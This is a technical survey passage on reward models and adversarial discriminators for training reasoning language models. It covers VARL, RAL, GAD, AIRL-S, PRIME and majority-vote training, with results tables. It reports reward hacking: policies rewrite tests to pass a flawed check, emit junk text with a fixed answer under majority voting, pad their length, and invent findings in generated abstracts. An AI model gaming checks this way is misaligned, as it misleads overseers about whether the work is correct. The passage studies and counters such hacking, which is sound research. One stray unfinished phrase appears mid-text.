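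It is also hard to say how much of this improvement comes from Claude's solutions. The reward model's positive examples also included the policy's own correct solutions, and without those the 3B model's average fell to 31.7, the same as with the answer check alone. PRIME, an earlier method that derives scores for each token from answer checks and uses no outside solutions, averaged 39.3 in mathematics with the 4B model, which is above the check alone and 2.3 points below the full method.

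Wu and colleagues also tried removing the answer check from the policy's reward. The 3B model still gained 13.6 points on MATH-500 over its untrained score of 46.0, compared with 17.6 when the check was the only reward. The learned reward therefore carries information about correctness. But not all of that information came from learning which solutions Claude wrote, because the check still sorted the policy's attempts into positive and negative examples for the reward model.

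### A check for correctness and human examples for manner

Another way to combine the two is to let the check decide whether an answer is right and use outside solutions only to teach how a good answer looks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this with a method called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). Its reward is a product:

$$R(y)=c(y)\,D(y)$$

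Here $c(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. Among the policy's answers, the discriminator trains only on those that pass, because its score for the others has no effect.

Multiplying prevents the worst effect of the source shortcut, seen in the previous section's example, where a wrong answer in the experts' house style scored above a right answer in the policy's own style. With VARL's reward and a perfect discriminator, style would still matter a great deal for right answers, which would earn 0.94 in the house style and 0.09 in the policy's style, but wrong answers would earn 0 in either.

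The first task was repairing Python programs. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 22,000 faulty programs written for programming contests, each paired with a human correction. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the check alone. But the policy trained on the check alone usually rewrote the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL's corrections were about as small as the human ones, which makes them easier for a programmer to review.

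In the second task, Countdown-Code, the policy has to fill in an arithmetic expression in one file and return it with a second file containing the test. The check is flawed because the policy can pass by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the demonstrations and cheated this way in a tenth of them. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers. Training on the flawed check after SFT led to cheating in more than 96% of answers, even with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

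The discriminator can discourage cheating because cheating is rarer in the demonstrations than in the output of a policy that has learned to cheat. Suppose cheating appears in a tenth of the demonstrations and in half of the policy's passing answers. A perfect discriminator would then score a cheating answer 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. This fits what happened in training, where cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. The discriminator would not discourage cheating if it were as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's output.

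The third task was story writing. As the "check", another language model judged whether the policy's story was better than a human-written one. The policy's win rate rose from 2% to 22%. Damani and colleagues also found a clear case of the source shortcut in this task. When the discriminator received the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Training became steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

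They also trained policies on the discriminator's output alone, without the check. In program repair, the edits were small but accuracy did not improve. On Countdown-Code, the policies cheated little, but accuracy did not improve meaningfully either. They attribute this to edit size being visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct programs, its reward would have worked like a check.

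### Can a reward model learn correctness from authorship?

RARO's critic also learns only from who wrote each answer, yet it greatly raised accuracy. The two results are compatible because Cai and colleagues made it much easier to identify the author by checking the answer.

The Countdown data included only puzzles that GPT-5 could solve, so every expert answer was right, while the policy initially solved 2.0%. A discriminator could therefore identify the expert in nearly every pair by checking the arithmetic. In program repair, the policy initially solved about 50%. Even if every human correction was right, a discriminator that judged only by correctness would identify the source of only 75% of solutions in an equal mix of human and policy repairs. The size of the edit is easier to detect and may well separate the two sources better.

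A Countdown expression also has little room for style, and a bare DeepMath answer has even less. A whole program has plenty.

The critic's instructions also affect what it learns. For mathematics, RARO prompts the critic to judge which of the two answers is correct, without mentioning who wrote them. The critic is a language model that can already do some mathematics, so it tries to judge correctness from the start, and the reward for identifying the expert's answer reinforces whatever part of that judgement works. VARL's discriminator has a newly added output layer that gives a probability without written reasoning, and it must learn from the examples what separates the two classes.

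Countdown-Code is harder to explain this way, because its answers are also short expressions inside a nearly fixed file. Newer work suggests the size of the discriminator and the length of training as possible explanations. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) introduce Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which trains a separate judge to tell reference answers from the policy's answers. The judge's probability that an answer is a reference answer is the policy's only reward for well-formed answers. The judge is given one answer at a time and does no written reasoning, so it lacks both of the aids RARO's critic has. As in RARO, it is never shown the policy's reasoning.

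RAL was tested on three tasks with known answers, and the answer checks were used only to measure the results. In the third task, the policy works out a molecule's chemical formula from its structure, written as a line of text. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the judge's size in brackets.

| Task | SFT | Answer check | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
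| Countdown-Code | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

A judge that learns only from who wrote each solution can match an answer check. On Countdown-Code, this took a 32-billion-parameter judge and about 4,000 training steps. Damani and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter discriminator on that task and trained for about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 problems in batches of 128). Some of their demonstrations also contained cheating solutions. Their result shows that a small discriminator doesn't learn correctness quickly, but leaves open how a larger one would do with more training.

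Bou and colleagues suggest that training works as a kind of curriculum. At first the judge can separate the sources by superficial features. Once the policy learns to copy those features, they no longer distinguish the sources, and the judge has to rely on something else. When the answer is a number, the main remaining difference is whether it is correct. The same thing happens in the previous section's example, where the reward for house style disappears once the policy has adopted it.

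The judge's one advantage over a check is that it can rank wrong answers. In the multiplication task, it tended to give higher scores to answers closer to the true product. A check gives every wrong answer 0, so the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. This may be why RAL did better than the check on chemical formulas, where the policy started with lower accuracy.

RAL was trained for longer than the methods it was compared with, and its leads on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margins of error. On chemical formulas, SFT did better than every form of reinforcement learning, so a developer with good reference answers should try SFT first. Because RARO and RAL both hide the policy's reasoning from the judge, neither shows that a judge could learn correctness from whole worked solutions, which can vary much more in style.

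When the answer is a long text, it can resemble an expert's without being correct. In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy to write abstracts for research grants from the title alone, using real abstracts of funded grants as references. Biomedical researchers comparing a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The later abstracts cite preliminary findings and build hypotheses on them. The policy had only the title, so it must have made those findings up. Including them raised the reward because real abstracts contain such findings and the judge could not check whether they were true.

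### Imitating a closed model through its text

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. Some methods use the teacher's probability for each token, but companies that sell access to their models often provide only the text. The usual method is then SFT on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses those answers as the positive examples for a discriminator, in a method called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

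The discriminator is a copy of the student with an output layer that gives a score $s$. For a teacher's answer $y_E$ and a student's answer $y$ to the same prompt, its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_E)-s(y)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. The discriminator therefore learns to put the teacher's answer above the student's for each prompt, and the student trains with GRPO to raise its own score. Unlike RARO's critic, the discriminator scores each answer separately when it gives the reward, so the student's training needs the teacher's answer only for the discriminator's updates.

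Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chat prompts and trained five student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on them. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rated the models' answers. On held-out prompts from the same collection, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after SFT and 50.8 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 after GAD. On three other sets of prompts, SFT helped the Qwen models little and sometimes lowered their scores, while GAD improved every student. Human raters preferred the GAD students' answers to the SFT students' more often than not.

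These ratings are of chat answers, so they are weak evidence about accuracy in mathematics. Length may also have raised the scores, since GPT-4o was instructed to rate level of detail, among other things. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 after SFT. Because its answers were a third longer than the teacher's, the student did not copy the teacher's style very closely, even though its whole reward came from a discriminator trained to recognise that teacher.

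A larger discriminator did not help. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator and 48.9 with one of its own size. Bou and colleagues found the opposite for their judges, possibly because their tasks have right answers that a stronger judge can find, whereas in open-ended chat a stronger discriminator may only get better at spotting small differences in wording. Ye and colleagues attribute their result to a loss of balance between the student and the discriminator.

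Several 2026 papers build on GAD or offer alternatives. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* keeps the student's earlier answers as negative examples for the discriminator, while the student still learns from new answers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* studies how GRPO turns the discriminator's scores into advantages, and *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* examines rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. A practical advantage of rubrics is that a developer can read them and remove any criterion that rewards only the teacher's style.

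## Using the model's own verified solutions as the positive examples

Where an answer check exists, the policy can supply its own good examples. The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample $k$ solutions to each problem from the policy.
2. Run the answer check on every solution.
3. Store the solutions that pass as positive examples.
4. Train the reward model and the policy, then sample again from the improved policy, which can solve more of the problems.

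Cobbe and colleagues used the first three steps in 2021. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by their final answers and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. STaR (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", added a loop in which the policy is fine-tuned on its own correct solutions and then sampled again. ReST-EM (2023) applied the same loop to larger models and interpreted it as expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in hidden data (here, the reasoning) and fitting a model to the completed data. Both methods discard the wrong solutions, whereas V-STaR (2024) trains a verifier on right and wrong solutions together. Math-Shepherd (2023) extends the check to single steps, using the completions of partial solutions described in the first section.

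### AIRL-S: a step-by-step reward from stored solutions

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's correct solutions to train a process reward model without step labels. The training data covers 160,000 questions, about 141,000 in mathematics and 19,000 in programming. The policy and the reward model both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model.

A replay buffer stores the solutions so that training can reuse them. It starts with correct solutions from the untrained policy. The method also allows solutions from other sources, but the experiments used self-generated ones. In each round, the policy writes eight solutions per question, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from the buffer's solutions. The policy then trains on the updated reward. Finally, the program adds the new correct solutions to the buffer and removes low-quality ones.

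The discriminator has the AIRL form described earlier, but it works on single steps instead of whole solutions. For a question $q$ and a step $C_i$ that follows the steps $C_{<i}$, the reward is $f_\phi(q,C_{\le i})-\log\pi_\theta(C_i\mid q,C_{<i})$, where $f_\phi$ is the learned score. The policy maximises a weighted sum of two objectives:

$$J=\lambda J_{\text{AIRL}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{GRPO}}$$

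$J_{\text{AIRL}}$ uses the learned step rewards, and $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ uses only the answer check. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights the two equally.

### What separates the examples when one model wrote them all

AIRL-S uses all of the policy's new solutions as negative examples, including the correct ones. A short calculation shows that this can still produce a sensible reward.

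Suppose the buffer held exactly the current policy's correct solutions. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of solving the problem, and let $v(s)$ be its chance of reaching the right answer after it has written the partial solution $s$. The policy writes $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(s)$. By Bayes' rule, $s$ begins a correct solution with probability $\pi_\theta(s)v(s)/p$. A perfect discriminator's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

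$$r(s)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)\,v(s)/p}{\pi_\theta(s)}=\log\frac{v(s)}{p}$$

The policy's own probability cancels, along with its general style, so the reward depends only on how much the solution so far has raised or lowered the chance of success. In the baker's problem, suppose the policy succeeds a quarter of the time. If its chance rises to 0.5 once it has correctly reached 18 rolls, the reward there is $\ln 2$, or +0.69. If it then takes half of 48 instead of half of 18, and its chance falls to 0.01, the reward is −3.22.

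The reward model therefore learns to reward a habit of wording only if solutions with that habit succeed more often, whereas training on an expert's solutions can teach it to reward a habit merely because the expert has it.

For a finished solution, $v$ is either 1 or 0. The reward is then $\log(1/p)$ for a right answer and minus infinity for a wrong one, so a perfect discriminator would reproduce the answer check. The learned reward can provide information beyond that check only by scoring unfinished solutions or generalizing to other problems.

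In practice, the buffer also contains solutions from earlier versions of the policy, so the discriminator can exploit changes in the policy's writing over time. It may also learn to reward features that merely accompany success, such as brevity if correct solutions tend to be short.

### How much the learned reward adds

After training with AIRL-S, the policy averaged 57.5% over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, up from 48.9% before. Jin and colleagues' test of different weights shows that much of this gain would have come from the answer check alone. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500, on 83 multiple-choice questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

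| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 33.7 | 79.4 |
| Answer check only ($\lambda=0$) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Both, equally weighted ($\lambda=0.5$) | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| Learned reward only ($\lambda=1$) | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

On AMC, the check alone accounts for 20.5 of the 25.3 points gained. The learned reward adds the other 4.8 points, or four questions. Its 3.6-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence because it amounts to 18 questions. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 came within two points of the equal split on every benchmark, so the exact balance matters little.

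The learned reward alone did better than the check on both mathematics benchmarks. The check was still used to choose the positive examples, as in Wu and colleagues' test without a check in the policy's reward.

Jin and colleagues also compared their policy with s1.1-7B, which is the same starting model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 42.2%, below the starting model. The whole drop came from programming, where its accuracy on LeetCode problems fell from 47.4% to 11.1%. On mathematics and science it matched or slightly beat the starting model, so we can learn little from the comparison about using outside solutions to train a reward model.

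### PRIME: token rewards from right and wrong answers

PRIME also learns from the policy's checked solutions, but it needs no separate scoring layer. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui, Yuan and colleagues use a complete language model $\pi_\phi$ as the reward model. It scores a solution by comparing its own probability for the text with that of a frozen reference model:

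$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Training converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1 and pushes it towards 1 for solutions that pass the check and towards 0 for those that fail. A solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score divides into one part per token:

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

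Suppose that after "4 × 12 =" the reward model gives "48" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.6. With $\beta=1$, the token's reward is $\ln 1.5$, or about +0.41. If the two probabilities for "46" are 0.02 and 0.1, that token's reward is about −1.61.

The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a weakness is that the training objective constrains only the total score of a finished solution, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of partial solutions.

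In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four solutions per problem, and the check marks each one as pass or fail. PRIME selects problems by how many of their solutions passed. It updates the reward model on the solutions to those problems and trains the policy on both the token rewards and the check's results. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO, which used the check's results alone, on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 800 steps, PRIME's average test accuracy was 3.7 points higher. A PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps.

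Cui and colleagues compared two reward models. One started as a copy of the policy's starting model, and the other was first trained on 500,000 extra examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The copy led to much better results despite less training. Cui and colleagues suspect distribution shift explains the difference, because the copy had learned to score only the policy's writing, which was what it then had to score.

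Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AIRL-S and with PRIME under the same conditions. AIRL-S averaged 55.3% over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, and PRIME averaged 50.2%. About two thirds of that gap comes from AIME, where AIRL-S solved eight of the 30 problems and PRIME solved five. On the other two benchmarks, AIRL-S led by 3.6 and 1.8 points. AIRL-S may well be better, but the difference is probably smaller than five points. Jin and colleagues also report that their reward model works on other models' answers.

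### Hard problems supply few examples

If the policy's chance of solving a problem is $p$, the chance of at least one correct solution in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With eight attempts, as in AIRL-S, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 94% for $p=0.3$ but only 8% for $p=0.01$. Reaching 94% for $p=0.01$ would take 284 attempts.

The number of stored solutions is even more lopsided. Eight attempts yield an average of 2.4 correct solutions at $p=0.3$ and 0.08 at $p=0.01$. A developer who stores every correct solution will collect 30 times as many from the easier problem. Storing at most one per problem only reduces the ratio to 12, so the reward model still has few examples of the reasoning that hard problems require.

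AIRL-S may make this worse, because its published algorithm draws each batch of questions from the buffer. If the algorithm is followed literally, the model would never retry a question that has no stored solution. A developer could avoid this by drawing questions from the full set and using the buffer only for positive examples.

Repeating the loop helps somewhat. If training raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.05, eight new attempts will produce at least one solution 34% of the time. The developer can also spend more attempts on the problems that have no solution yet, but this takes more computing time. STaR takes less by giving the policy the right answer to a problem it failed and prompting it for reasoning that leads to that answer. This produces examples for hard problems, but the policy can write plausible reasoning toward a given answer without solving the problem, and the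 answer check cannot detect this. Outside solutions avoid this problem if their reasoning is sound, but their style differs from the policy's.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Even without a hint, many solutions that pass the check are flawed. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found an error in 26% of those with a right answer. One example involves four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The solution gives the right answer, two weighings, but it begins by weighing the first two coins against the last two. These would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are invalid.

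How common such cases are depends on the problem's difficulty. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of valid reasoning, which for simplicity always gives the right answer, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha+\epsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 10% of the time ($\epsilon = 0.1$), the share of stored solutions with flawed reasoning is 9% when the policy reasons validly half the time and 66% when it does so one time in twenty. Hard problems therefore yield the fewest and least reliable stored solutions. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand and found that flawed reasoning was more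 common on harder problems.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the flaws in solutions that reached correct answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with an answer check. The most common flaw, found in 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. In 22 cases, the numbers happened to work out, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In 21 cases, the model jumped from confused reasoning to the right result, which the paper calls a "Miracle Step".

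Memory may explain many of the jumps. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. A model that already has the answer available can reach it without a sound derivation, and the check rewards it either way.

Stronger models make these errors too. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are much higher than a developer should expect in general, because they chose the questions for this fault.

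The reasoning can also become irrelevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks with an answer check. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. They also gave the reasoning to another model, with any statement of the answer removed. On 17 tasks, the second model was less able to work out an answer from the reasoning alone after the Qwen model had been trained. If the reasoning doesn't influence the answer, a reward model trained on its steps learns from text that didn't contribute to the success.

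Several remedies address these flaws, at different points in the process:

- **Filter the correct solutions.** Ye, Yu and colleagues' method, PROF, has an existing process reward model score the steps and keeps the correct solutions with the highest averages.
- **Judge the reasoning against a rubric.** Mang and colleagues write criteria for each problem and have a reward model score the whole solution against them.
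- **Check the reasoning more than once.** *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has a model verify each solution three times.
- **Teach good reasoning first.** Yu and colleagues found that SFT on a small set of good solutions before reinforcement learning made the reasoning matter more. Adding rewards for their two measures also worked, without lowering accuracy.

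The filter is the easiest to add to a buffer of positive examples. In Ye, Yu and colleagues' sample, dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones. By my calculation's standards

The filter modestly reduced the share of flawed solutions, from 26% to 18%, but also discarded 44% of the sound ones. Training still benefited, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaging 51.7% over five mathematics benchmarks with the filter and 49.9% with the answer check alone. Adding the process scores to the reward instead of filtering by them lowered the average to 47.3%, because the policy learned to earn high scores with long, repetitive solutions. Among the trained policies' solutions with right answers, Claude found errors in 8% without the filter and 6% with it.

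Rubrics had a larger effect. They cut Miracle Steps by 71%. With them, the share of AIME 2024 problems that had at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Rubrics also require criteria for every training problem.

Repeated checking works well only if the checks make independent errors. If one check approves 20% of flawed solutions, fewer than 1% would pass three independent checks. But a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, and requiring three approvals also rejects more of the sound solutions.

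The answer check can itself be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested a checker that allows a small relative error when it compares numbers. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer at 10,000 or above. These errors do not average out, because they always favour the same wrong answers. The paper proposes testing the checker in advance by rewriting a right answer in an equivalent form, which the checker should accept, and then changing the answer's meaning, which the checker should reject.

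### Step labels from the model's own continuations

Unlike AIRL-S and PRIME, Math-Shepherd's older approach labels individual steps, using a check of the final answer to judge the steps before it. Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, followed this approach, generating eight continuations from each step and counting the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer.

These labels measure whether a model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of noticing and repairing a mistake. The coverage formula gives a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, in which case the mistake counts as a correct step. On a hard problem, a correct step might leave only a 5% chance of success. There is then a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step counts as wrong.

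Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. The score, out of 100, combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
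| Continuations, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best result with the fewest solutions. The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the labels.

Their remedy is to keep a solution only if the continuations and the judging model agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the solutions pass this filter, and a reward model trained on them performs about as well as one trained on all the judgements. The 7-billion-parameter model that the Qwen team released was trained on data filtered this way and scores 73.5. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to make training less dependent on precise labels by adding negative examples that need no human labelling and using a loss that contrasts steps with one another.

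Methods without step labels have the same problem. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which derives provisional labels from the final answer. The ideal AIRL-S reward, $\log(v(s)/p)$, also depends on the chance of success, so it would hardly penalise a mistake that the policy usually repairs. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model of PRIME's type on solutions with right answers but wrong steps. It located the error in 27% of them, compared with 38% for the model trained on human labels and 54% for the released model. A reward model that learns only from final answers is therefore poorly suited to filtering flawed solutions out of its own positive examples.

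### When the check is a majority vote

If nobody knows the answer to a problem, the policy's most common answer can stand in for it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that agreed with the majority. A developer could instead use the majority vote to select positive examples.

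A vote picks the right answer when that answer is the most common one, even if most attempts fail. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and the errors are scattered, the vote will usually pick it. If 20% are right and 30% make the same mistake, the vote will usually pick the mistake, and more samples make this more likely.

At first, training on the vote worked almost as well as training on known answers. On two of three training sets, both methods reached about the same best accuracy on separate test problems. On the third, a collection of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, the policy trained on the vote reached about 75% of the accuracy eventually achieved with known answers. Its accuracy collapsed after 400 to 600 steps, while its reward rose sharply.

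The policy learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, so all 32 solutions matched the majority and earned the full reward. A discriminator would not prevent this. If a share $m$ of the solutions agrees with the majority and these serve as positive examples, the calculation for AIRL-S gives them an ideal reward of $\log(1/m)$, whether or not they are correct.

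Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stop early.** They tracked accuracy on problems with known answers, for which 1% of DAPO was enough. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set.
- **Fix the votes in advance.** They took the majority answers from the original model and did not update them. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, because the policy could no longer change the target by changing its answers.
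- **Start with easy problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model succeeded or agreed with itself most often. The policy trained for three passes without collapsing and came close to the accuracy from known answers on the full set.

Selecting by agreement doesn't require known answers, but it leaves out the problems for which the policy has the fewest correct solutions. Fixed votes keep those problems in the data, but they also keep any mistakes the original model made consistently.

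## Mixing the two sources and choosing negative examples

A developer who has expert solutions and a way to check answers can use both the expert's solutions and the policy's own correct ones as positive examples. The reward model then learns that good solutions come in more than one style. The negative examples need as much thought, because a discriminator learns whatever separates them from the positive ones.

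### How R-AIRL builds its two sets

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, the first version of their paper on R-AIRL, used a plain split. Expert solutions were positive examples and the policy's solutions were negative ones, together with copies of both that contained planted errors. The revised version sorts the policy's solutions by their final answers:

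- The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions that reach the expert's answer.
- The negative examples are policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with planted errors.

For the baker's problem, whose answer is 9, the two sets might look like this:

| Solution | Writer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18 after the morning. Half of 18 is 9, so 18 − 9 = 9 are left. Answer: 9 | Expert | Positive |
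| She starts with 4 × 12 = 48 rolls and sells 30, which leaves 18. In the afternoon she sells half of those 18, which is 9. That leaves 9. The answer is 9. | Policy | Positive |
| She starts with 4 × 12 = 48 rolls and sells 30, which leaves 18. In the afternoon she sells half of those 18, which is 8. That leaves 10. The answer is 10. | Policy | Negative |
| 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18 after the morning. Half of 18 is 9, so 18 − 9 = 9 are left. Answer: 18 | Expert, with a planted error | Negative |

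Each style now appears under both labels, so a reward model that recognises only the writer can't sort the four solutions.

A program inserts the errors. In the first version, it flipped the sign of an operation, shifted a number by a small random amount, or replaced the final answer with an earlier result, as in the last row of the table. Flipping a sign would turn "48 − 30 = 18" into "48 + 30 = 18". If the program changed nothing else, the final answer would still be 9 and the solution would pass an answer check. Because the program made the change, it can still label the solution as negative.

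### What mixing does to the reward

In the earlier house-style example, the experts are right 95% of the time and use the house style 90% of the time. The policy is right 70% of the time and uses that style in 5% of its solutions. With the plain split, a perfect discriminator gives +1.10 to a wrong answer in the house style.

Suppose half the positive examples are expert solutions and half are correct policy solutions. Wrong answers in the house style make up 4.5% of the expert half and none of the policy half, so they are 2.25% of the positives. The negatives are the policy's wrong solutions, 5% of which use the house style. The reward for a wrong answer in the house style falls to $\ln(0.0225/0.05)$, or −0.80.

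If we next replace half the negatives with expert solutions that contain planted errors, and 90% of those solutions are in the house style, that style's share of the negatives rises to 47.5% and the reward falls to $\ln(0.0225/0.475)$, or −3.05.

| Solution | Plain split | Mixed positives | Mixed positives and planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, house style | +3.20 | No upper limit | No upper limit |
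| Wrong, house style | +1.10 | −0.80 | −3.05 |
| Right, policy's own style | −1.95 | No upper limit | No upper limit |
| Wrong, policy's own style | −4.04 | −5.94 | −5.35 |

In the last two columns, the scores for right answers have no upper limit because the negatives no longer include any right answers. A real discriminator would give them a high but finite score.

Mixing the positives puts every right answer above every wrong one, but a wrong answer still gains 5.14 points by switching to the house style, the same as under the plain split. The planted errors cut that bonus to 2.30. Most of the remaining bonus comes from the experts' own mistakes, which count as positive examples and are mostly in the house style.

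The change also affects what a real discriminator learns first. Under the plain split, a classifier that used only style would label 92.5% of examples correctly, and one that used only correctness would label 62.5% correctly. With mixed positives, those figures become 71% and 99%. Adding planted errors lowers the style-only classifier's accuracy to 50%, which is chance.

Style becomes useless here because expert text makes up the same share of both sets. To keep the shares equal for a problem with one expert solution, $S$ correct policy solutions and $F$ failed ones, a developer would need

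$$n=\frac{F}{S}$$

expert copies with planted errors. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, that means three copies. If 12 succeed, one copy for every three problems is enough. This is a rule of thumb from an idealised example, and it assumes that the planted errors leave the style intact.

The formula doesn't help when all the policy's attempts at a problem fail. The expert's solution is then the only positive example and all the policy's solutions are negative, just as in the plain split. A policy with a 1% chance of success will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. Mixing therefore helps least with the hardest problems, although what the reward model learns from easier ones may carry over. For a problem with no successes, a developer could leave out the policy's failures and compare the expert's solution only with damaged copies of it.

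### Which ingredient does the work

Fanconi and colleagues tested these ingredients separately with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K. They measured the policy's accuracy after training, the reward model's AUROC, and the correlation between its rewards and correctness. The AUROC is the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

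| Examples for the reward model | Policy's pass@1 (%) | AUROC (%) | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split | 31 | 62 | 0.18 |
| With answer agreement | 56 | 77 | 0.47 |
| With answer agreement and planted errors | About the same | Up to 85 | 0.54 |

Sorting the policy's solutions by answer made the largest difference, adding 25 points to pass@1. The planted errors made the reward model better at ranking solutions but hardly changed the policy, possibly because AUROC compares solutions across different problems, while GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem. A reward model can get better at ranking solutions across problems without getting much better at ranking attempts at a single problem.

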